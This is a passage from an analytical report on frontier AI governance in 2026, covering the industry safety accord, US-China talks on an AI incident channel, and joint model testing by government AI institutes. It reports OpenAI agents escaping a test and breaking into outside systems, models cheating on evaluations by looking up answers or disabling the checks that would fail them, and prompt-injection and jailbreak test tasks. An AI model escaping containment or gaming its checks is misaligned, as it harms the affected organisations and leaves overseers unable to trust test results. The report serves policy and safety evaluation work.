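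Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They will meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which could still lead to a shared method. However, six competitors would be writing the method used to test their own companies. None of the four layers requires the auditor's findings to be published.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Amodei signed the accord, but wrote in his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense" to turn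 the four layers into law over time, which is the only hint of a legal duty that Google, Meta and xAI gave in the accord.

### Where the other companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Declaration. Microsoft and Mistral AI signed only in Paris, where they accepted a common evaluation framework in principle and outside evaluation "where appropriate". Google, Meta and xAI signed only in Washington.

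Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Holding them back is quite different from Amodei's proposal, because a company would still develop the dangerous model and use it internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents escaped.

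Z.ai has gone furthest of the Chinese companies in what it has signed: the Seoul commitments and, later, the Red Lines call for an enforceable international agreement. A broader group of 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and to test their models by attacking them. These promises resemble those of Western companies, but they do not require Chinese and American laboratories to run the same tests or share the results with each other.

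The table shows what each company has endorsed in the texts and statements above.

| Company | Shared method of risk assessment | Outside testing | Legal duty | International rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, common tests | Yes, and has promised embedded evaluators | Yes, for the few leading developers | Yes, including on when to slow or stop |
| Anthropic | Yes, starting among democracies | Yes, and METR has staff inside | Yes | Yes, if governments can check compliance |
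| Microsoft | In principle | Where appropriate | Compliance with standards that national authorities recognise | Non-binding Paris Declaration |
| Mistral AI | In principle | Where appropriate | Compliance with standards that national authorities recognise | Non-binding Paris Declaration |
| Google | Will discuss standards with the other Accord signatories | Yes, by an auditor it chooses | Perhaps later | Hassabis supports Amodei's plan, which includes them |
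| Meta | Will discuss standards with the other Accord signatories | Yes, by an auditor it chooses | Perhaps later | Voluntary Seoul commitments only |
| xAI | Will discuss standards with the other Accord signatories | Yes, by an auditor it chooses | Perhaps later | Musk endorsed Amodei's call without details |
| Z.ai | Own framework, under the Seoul commitments | To be considered as appropriate | Yes, for red lines | Yes, enforceable red lines |

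All eight companies accept outside testing in some form, but they agree much less on whether anyone should have the power to require it. A common standard would be easiest to build on outside assessment of each company's safeguards, which the Paris and Washington signatories have in common, but the two groups have so far planned to develop their standards separately.

### Why a company might want rules

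The simplest explanation is that the companies are worried. Amodei and his colleagues see test results that outsiders do not, and he dates his change of mind to particular events in the summer. OpenAI now supports some California bills it had declined to endorse, and says it reconsidered because its models recently became much more capable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for "extreme caution". The employees' letter also suggests that the concern is sincere and not limited to executives, though many employees of AI companies own shares and so have some interest in how the industry looks.

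Another explanation is that a company would rather follow one rule than 50. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor about a "patchwork" drawn from some 1,000 state bills, and asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race with California's aerospace companies tangled in state rules. In its letter to the governor, OpenAI recommended that California avoid duplicating the requirements of similar democratic governments, such as those in the EU's code of practice for AI models.

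The company now calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules and Congress later makes them national. Lehane, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presents this as the groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. A single rule, which supporters of a common testing standard also want, becomes a problem if it is weak and prevents anyone from passing a stronger one. Lehane answers that harmonising rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

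A desire for legal protection explains Anthropic's position less well. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes.

Critics more often suspect that the leading companies want to keep others from catching up. When OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to tighten its AI safety law, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's intention. Testing and audits cost roughly the same however many customers a company has, so they burden small companies more. Lehane replies that the rules should cover only the leading laboratories and not entrench incumbents.

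His exemption would protect a start-up that makes an app. It would do less for a company like Mistral, which would face the full cost of compliance if it came close to the frontier, while earning far less than OpenAI. A slowdown could also preserve the current ranking, because the leaders would stay in front if every company slowed by the same amount. Amodei presents this as an advantage, saying that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, took the same point as proof of bad faith and accused him of trying to curb China's AI development through "regulatory monopolies".

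The timing of Amodei's September essay has also made people suspicious. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering. Some readers took the essay for marketing, according to Alberto, and Quartz had already called his January essay partly "a positioning statement". Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture (wanting to shape the rules to suit itself), but he says it has tried to put caution before speed and profit.

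The marketing theory seems the weakest of these, because warning investors that a product might take over the internet is an unlikely way to sell shares. The others can be true at once. A company may fear an accident, dislike having 50 regulators and welcome the trouble a new law would cause its rivals. These motives matter less for governments than they might seem to, because a rule can be good even if a company benefits from it. Governments should be more careful about the details that companies want to write themselves, such as who counts as a frontier developer and who picks the auditor.

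## The United States and China

The United States and China do not appear to have published a joint text on AI. The two governments release separate accounts after each meeting, and outsiders have to infer what was agreed from where the accounts overlap. Both governments say they have set up a dialogue on AI and will create a line for warning each other about incidents. The evidence that they also agreed to exchange testing methods and to require human involvement in major military decisions comes mainly from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

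| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Whose account | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | An exchange of views | Each government's own | No joint text |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | The same point in two separate statements |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan to coordinate on AI threats | Press | Apparently none on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments | Two lists of outcomes, with different terms |
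| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | More cooperation on AI risks; human involvement in major military decisions | China for the first, Bessent for the second | A Chinese statement; no American one by the next day |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, as reported by Pakistan Today, China sent officials responsible for technology, economic planning, the internet and foreign affairs, and the United States sent officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The ministry listed nobody from either country's defence establishment.

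Each side mostly explained its own policies. The Chinese officials argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in the field. The White House said afterwards that its officials had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The governments announced no joint work and apparently held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

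In Lima six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two countries' firmest commitment on AI, because both governments published it and it concerns one identifiable decision. It required little change from either country, since the United States had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 nuclear review and neither country was known to be planning to let software launch a missile. The agreement does not cover software that advises the person who decides, so a president who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly detected incoming missiles would still be in control in the sense the leaders meant.

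### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. TechCentral published *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026) during the visit, but the visit's best-documented results were economic. The two leaders chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

The AI talks became more specific on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to The Tribune's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. A day later he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to a formal dialogue with an "incident line". He also wanted them to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. At that point Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an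 AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

China confirmed both the dialogue and the channel within a week. Bessent had described them correctly before China did, which lends some credibility to his account of the later points that China has not confirmed.

Diplomats and technology officials led the talks in Geneva. Bessent and He, who now lead them, have more influence over their presidents but know less about AI. They also negotiate tariffs, which makes it easier for either government to suspend the AI talks during a trade dispute.

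After Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, each government published a list of results. The White House list, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a further exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items but calls the technology AI throughout. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term "Super Intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

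The choice of term could affect how the line is used. No "SI incident" has ever happened in the usual sense of superintelligence, and Trump clearly means something broader. According to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, the White House says the term describes "the applicable emerging technologies", but it does not make clear which technologies those are. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether an incident should be raised on the line.

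CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### What an incident warning would need

Bessent described the channel more fully in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. Either country could use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the prepared text released by the Treasury.

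The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the purpose of such warnings. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Shanghai instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American computers and suspected an American spy agency. A quick message from Washington that the agents had escaped from a test could have prevented retaliation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who fears this kind of misreading. He thinks the countries lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one.

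The two governments would first need a shared definition of the incidents to be reported, and "serious" is a poor one. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to records about individual patients. An American official might call that minor. If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's computers, officials in Beijing would probably have thought it serious before they knew what it had read. The governments would have fewer arguments if they defined incidents by what happened rather than how bad it was. They could agree, for example, to report every case in which an AI agent enters a computer system in the other country without permission.

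The two countries would also need a time limit for reporting incidents, because "promptly" could mean an hour or a month. A 24-hour limit, for example, would have to start when someone discovers the incident, since OpenAI and Anthropic both learned of their models' break-ins only afterward. Each country would need its own rule requiring companies to report quickly. The first message could be two sentences long and admit that the facts were uncertain, because lawyers would probably delay a message that had to be complete while they worked on the wording.

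Someone then has to receive the message. A useful contact point would have staff at all hours who understood AI agents and could reach both the people who run the affected computers and the military. LaRoche points to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. The hotline those governments set up in 1963 carried written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than speech. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

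The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The AI line would need to connect to whatever they set up, since officers might see the effects of an escaped agent before a civilian office learned the cause.

Protecting secrets may be the hardest requirement. To defend itself, the country under attack needs to know which systems the agent entered, which internet addresses it used and how to block it, but not the model's weights or how the company trained it. If the agent got in through a previously unknown security hole, however, and Washington told Beijing about it, Chinese defenders could close the hole, but Chinese hackers could also use it against any American company that had not yet done so. The sender could reduce this danger by publishing a fix at the same time, although a fix may take weeks to write. Both governments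 would also have to accept that a warning is not an admission of guilt, or they would have a strong reason to stay silent.

A warning could also be a lie, since a government caught carrying out a deliberate cyberattack might blame a runaway agent. The recipient could partly check this story by asking the sender to stop the agent and provide records of the test. If the attack continued, the excuse would be less believable. But records detailed enough to prove the story might contain secrets the sender wanted to protect.

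### Exchanging testing methods

An incident line can work even if the two countries test their models differently, but Bessent's other proposal is closer to a common standard. In the same speech, he said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would also cover how to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

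Under this modest plan, the two countries would describe their methods to each other, but neither would have to adopt the other's. Bessent did not promise that they would share test results or let each other's experts test a model.

China's September list covers "risks and benefits" in general and does not include testing. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Xinhua report on the speech, mentions the new dialogue but not the testing exchange or the alert channel. These omissions are weak evidence of China's position, because China had already confirmed the channel. The safest reading is that the Americans want to discuss testing and the Chinese have not publicly agreed or refused.

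Some methods would be easy to share. Each country benefits if the other keeps its test sites isolated from the internet, because an escaped agent can reach computers across the border in seconds. Sharing rules for isolation and monitoring would reveal little about how capable a model is. Officials could also compare what testers record, such as the number of runs and the tools the model had.

Methods for measuring dangerous abilities are much more sensitive. Test questions about making a biological weapon could help someone make one. A good test harness also makes a model perform better, so an American laboratory that shared its harness might improve a Chinese competitor's product. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, suggests that cooperation could begin with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. He warns that distrust could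 slow even this exchange.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), which relied on Xinhua. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that he had also talked about human control in Washington in September. His words are close to the first demand in the Call, which China has not signed.

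The Chinese government also announced that both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, noted that the United States had not yet published its own account.

On the American side, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Global Times account of Xi's remarks does not mention the agreement.

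One explanation is that the leaders discussed the point but China has not yet published it, as happened with the incident channel in September. Another is that Xi made a general remark about human control, which Bessent took as a military commitment. China published the 2024 nuclear agreement immediately, so its silence this time is a reason for caution.

Even Bessent's own account is inconsistent in its wording. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. A drone that selected and struck one truck by itself would violate the first version, but it would probably satisfy the other two if a general had approved the wider operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who receives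 a copy of the order is involved in some sense.

If the last version is the right one, the agreement covers many more weapons than the Lima statement but sets a lower standard for the people who use them. There is no agreed way to check compliance. An investigator who examined a missile afterwards could rarely tell whether a person or a program had chosen its target.

Any such rule would also not bind Russian forces unless Russia joined. Trump called in September for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China, according to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). After their own talks, he and Xi held a planned three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen.

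### Rival plans for global governance

The American government prefers direct deals like these to a worldwide system. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, criticises burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct from international bodies, and directs American officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He repeated this position a year later.

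Trump has also resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails for a similar reason. Bessent made a slightly different argument in the CNBC interview, saying that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. On this view, the United States should talk to China about safety while keeping it behind. Those aims are compatible as long as Chinese officials do not conclude that the talks are meant to keep China behind.

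China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at a conference in Shanghai three days after the American plan. It calls on governments to build a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, share information about threats, and work on technical standards through existing international bodies. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization there, with headquarters probably in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea again at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea.

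These plans also serve China's interests. Developing countries hold a large majority in the UN General Assembly, and many of them want cheap access to AI and have good relations with Beijing. An organisation based in Shanghai would give China influence over the agenda and the staff. American suspicion is therefore understandable, but the American preference for bilateral talks also serves American interests, because the United States has the stronger AI industry and would have to persuade only one other government.

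China's stated policy is fairly close to the Call, which also proposes an international institution and common standards. China may have stayed away because the Call demands mandatory testing and independent evaluation, which would open Chinese laboratories to outsiders. It may also prefer its own organisation to a Nordic proposal, or see no reason to accept duties that the United States refuses. China has not confirmed any of these reasons.

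In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had drafted. Neither resolution was binding or gave anyone the right to inspect a company.

### The chip rules of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Earlier controls mainly limited which chips Chinese companies could buy. The new rules also restrict remote use, including by Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres outside China. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own.

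China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has some leverage. It had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons, but the suspension was to end later in November. The wider trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

One argument for the controls is that they could improve safety. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so a country that cannot get them will probably fall further behind, and American companies with a longer lead could take the time to test more carefully. But few companies have tied caution to their lead. Anthropic did so in its revised policy, under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead. A longer lead might encourage other companies to go faster.

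American controls on chip exports make it riskier for Chinese officials to be open about AI. A meaningful test report includes how much computing power the testers used, and an incident report might have to specify where the model was running. If that was a rented data centre in Malaysia, the report could help American officials close it to Chinese customers. A Chinese laboratory would then have reason to leave out the information that makes test results comparable. The United States could offer not to use safety reports to enforce its chip rules, though American politicians would probably object.

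The Americans kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to Stanciuc. That probably made it easier to agree on an incident line, but it left unanswered a complaint that Chinese officials had made in Geneva two years earlier. In Washington, Xi said the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other" (Hindustan Times, *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). Less than two months later, the US government announced the chip rules, which are a way of guarding against China.

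They also raise doubts about who speaks for the American government. Bessent leads the talks with China, but the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick issues the chip rules, and Bessent had publicly described differences between his department and Lutnick's. After Shenzhen he played these down and said everyone was following the president's instructions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing blamed the divisions for the latest restrictions. If so, they might doubt that Bessent could keep a promise about AI even if he meant it.

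The dispute has not stopped the AI talks so far. China announced more cooperation on AI three days after the new rules, when it could easily have cancelled. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, still expects little substantive change from meetings between the leaders, because the United States has chosen strategic competition.

### The plans for Miami

Trump and Xi intend to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of the trade truce, so AI may get little of their time. The politics could also become harder in January, when a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press the administration for strict controls on advanced chips.

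The incident line would be the easiest AI item to finish in Miami, since both governments have announced it. Each would have to name an office to staff it, and the two would have to agree on a short list of incidents that must be reported. An agreement on testing would take longer, because China has not said publicly that it wants one.

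## Joint testing by government AI institutes

The United States and China have yet to exchange testing methods, but a network of ten government AI institutes, including the American one, has been comparing methods since 2024. Its members have tested the same models together three times. In the first joint test, three institutes gave one model three different scores on the same school maths problems.

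### The Network and its members

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The United States, Japan and South Korea signed neither the Call at its launch nor the Paris Declaration, so the Network is one of the few places where they work on shared testing with governments that signed.

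The institutes' network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, because the members had mostly studied how to measure models rather than which ones to allow.

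| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed: two in the fraud and data-leak tests, two in the hacking tests |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks; two sets of hacking tasks | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
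| Languages | 14 in the multilingual test | 10 | 9 in the fraud and data-leak tests |
| Runs | Not stated | One per language; ten per hacking task | One per language and model; ten per hacking task |

### One model, three scores

The institutes started with easy public tests because they wanted to compare procedures rather than learn anything new about Meta's Llama model. On the maths problems, Singapore initially reported 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

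To find the cause, the institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they had set different limits on the length of an answer, and their software extracted the final number from the text in different ways. A model that reaches the limit partway through a calculation gets no credit for it, even if its arithmetic is correct. After the corrections, the model's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

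The scores on the reading test, which includes questions that the passage does not answer, were even further apart: 73.3% in Britain, 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States. This time the institutes had made no mistakes, but they had prompted the model differently. The American institute asked the model to reason first and spent extra time improving the instructions. Britain and Singapore both used basic instructions, Britain with no examples and Singapore with four.

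The British and American scores were more than nine points apart, although each had a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. A margin of error covers chance variation within one method, so it does not indicate what another method would have found. Debugging could not settle which reading score was right either, because the institutes had chosen to give the model different amounts of help, and the right amount depends on what a government wants to know.

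### Ten languages and a lenient judge

For the February 2025 exercise, Singapore tested two open models in ten languages to see whether their safeguards worked equally well in each. Reviewers from the institutes judged whether the replies were relevant and avoided enabling harm. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable on average. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15% of those in English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules.

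The institutes also had another model grade the replies, because human review of thousands of them is slow and expensive. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. The most common disagreement was over replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The grading model accepted these replies because of the warning. In one test, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The tested model explained what the hair sample needed to contain and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grading model rated this reply acceptable, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

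Reviewers also had to decide which country's law to apply. Canada's institute found that a prompt involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a copyright test there, because the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016. A refusal that was correct elsewhere would have been needless in Canada. A common standard would need to specify whose law applies, or avoid questions whose answers depend on national law.

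The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the hacking part of the exercise went more smoothly because the institutes had agreed on their prompts beforehand. But the British institute ran all of those tests, so there were no results from other institutes to compare. This was therefore limited evidence that a common method would work in several countries.

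### Testing agents

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of fraud and data-leak task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In the third, the request was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, for example by sending private information to someone with the same name as the intended recipient.

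The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. These scores are much lower than in February's conversation tests, although the models and tasks were different. They also reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A government that saw only the pass rate might think stronger safeguards were needed when the model just lacked the skill to complete the tasks.

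Model judges did worse here than in February. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. They were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the scores.

For the hacking tasks, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied one setting at a time. The choice of task set mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, hurt one model's performance but not the other's, probably because the second model had other settings that limited randomness. A standard that fixed the temperature but not these other settings would therefore have affected the two models differently.

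### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. In each, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. France, South Korea, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran some tests in the third. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, translated and labelled data, and helped analyse the hacking results, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise.

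Canada is in the same position, so a lack of money does not fully explain it, and Adan and colleagues could not tell whether either country had wanted a larger role. They argue that a country can contribute to a test without being able to run one independently. This matters for the Call, whose signatories want every region to have access to "trusted evaluation". The AI models used as judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to spot the errors in Kiswahili, but Singapore controlled the scoring.

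The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used American code for some of the hacking tasks. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. If they are right, the Network's last published joint test came before the incidents of 2026.

The American and British institutes have also worked together outside the Network. They both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, but NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, says they ran "separate but complementary tests". Running separate tests let them cover more dangers but did not show whether they would get the same score on the same test. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

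### The first best-practice document

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for instance, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, report each test separately, and write conclusions that policymakers can understand.

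The Network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, followed with more detailed guidance at a meeting in Seoul in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can mark. The Network recommends that they first define exactly what they want to measure. They should then check that a test measures this, that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers during training.

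The Network's most specific advice is about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. It advises evaluators to try out prompts and settings on one set of questions and use a separate set for the final score, so that they don't tune the model on the questions used to score it. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final test.

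Evaluators should also run each question several times, report the uncertainty, and check automated marking against human judgement. Their records should include the model version, the company that hosted it, all the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. When comparing models, they should mark all answers the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to measure the most it can do.

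Following this advice would probably have caught Singapore's maths problem in 2024, because evaluators would have compared their early results with the developer's and investigated large differences. It would not have removed the gap in the reading scores, because evaluators would still have chosen their own prompts.

The guidance does not cover how to build a new test or interpret a result. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and of how a model is inclined to behave, along with most of the problems specific to testing agents. These areas bear most directly on loss of control. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

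Several questions remain open even for the simpler tests. The Network has not decided whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice, or what evaluators with little money should do first. In February, members also asked whether every test should rest on a theory of how an ability leads to harm, how to test a whole AI product and not just the model inside it, and how much to publish.

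France's institute suggests starting with small tests and first asking what decision the results will inform. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust the results, but to withhold sensitive material, such as questions about chemical weapons.

The Paris Declaration's signatories promised to publish results in a standardised format. But when Network members discussed report templates with industry, they also could not agree on how flexible a template should be.

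### Why scores do not travel

By 2026, differences in method could produce much larger gaps in results than the institutes had found in their maths and reading tests. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

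A model might cheat on a test by looking up the answers online or switching off the check that would have failed it. Testers can count such a run as a failure, exclude it or count it as a success. The model's estimated ability is lowest under the first option and highest under the third. Counting the run as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although safety testers would also want to know how good it is at finding loopholes. UK AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers cannot treat it as rare.

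The harness can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. If a law required extra safeguards at 90%, the choice of harness would determine whether Astra needed them.

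Two institutes could even test different versions of a model under the same name. NAAIMES warns that a model's abilities can differ noticeably between hosting companies, for example because one has compressed it to save money.

Test results can also be confusing because testers combine repeated attempts in different ways. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task each time, its average score is 30%. But if the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The average is more useful to a company that wants a reliable assistant, while the chance of at least one success matters more to a bank worried about hackers, because an attacker can usually try again.

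### What ten runs can show

Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete a certain simulated attack at least 50% of the time. Testers run the simulation ten times, and the model succeeds three times. Its 30% score appears well below the threshold, but ten runs are a small sample.

A 95% Wilson interval, a common way to express this uncertainty, gives a range of plausible success rates. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the range is about 11% to 60%, so the model's true success rate could be above the threshold.

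If another model succeeds in six of ten runs, its interval is about 31% to 83%. Ten runs are therefore too few to show whether either model's true rate is above the 50% threshold, or to show reliably which model is better at hacking.

With 100 runs and the same scores, the intervals would shrink to about 22–40% and 50–69%. The weaker model would then be clearly below the threshold and the stronger one only just above it. It would take thousands of runs to tell which side of the threshold a model was on if its true rate was 48% or 52%.

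Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty stopped falling much after about five attempts per task, but they were averaging over dozens of tasks. A government that relies on one long simulation has only its repeated runs to average, so the finding doesn't necessarily apply to it. On between 49% and 57% of the tasks in the easier of their two hacking sets, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

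### What a standard would have to fix

A usable standard would need rules on at least five things, and some of them involve political choices as well as technical ones.

| Item | A possible rule | What people would still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Publish one score from a common harness and one from the strongest available | Who decides which harness is strongest |
| Budget | State the limits on time and computing power, and raise them until the score stops improving | How much a real attacker would spend |
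| Number of runs | Keep testing until the interval is clear of the threshold, up to a fixed maximum | What to do if the result is still uncertain |
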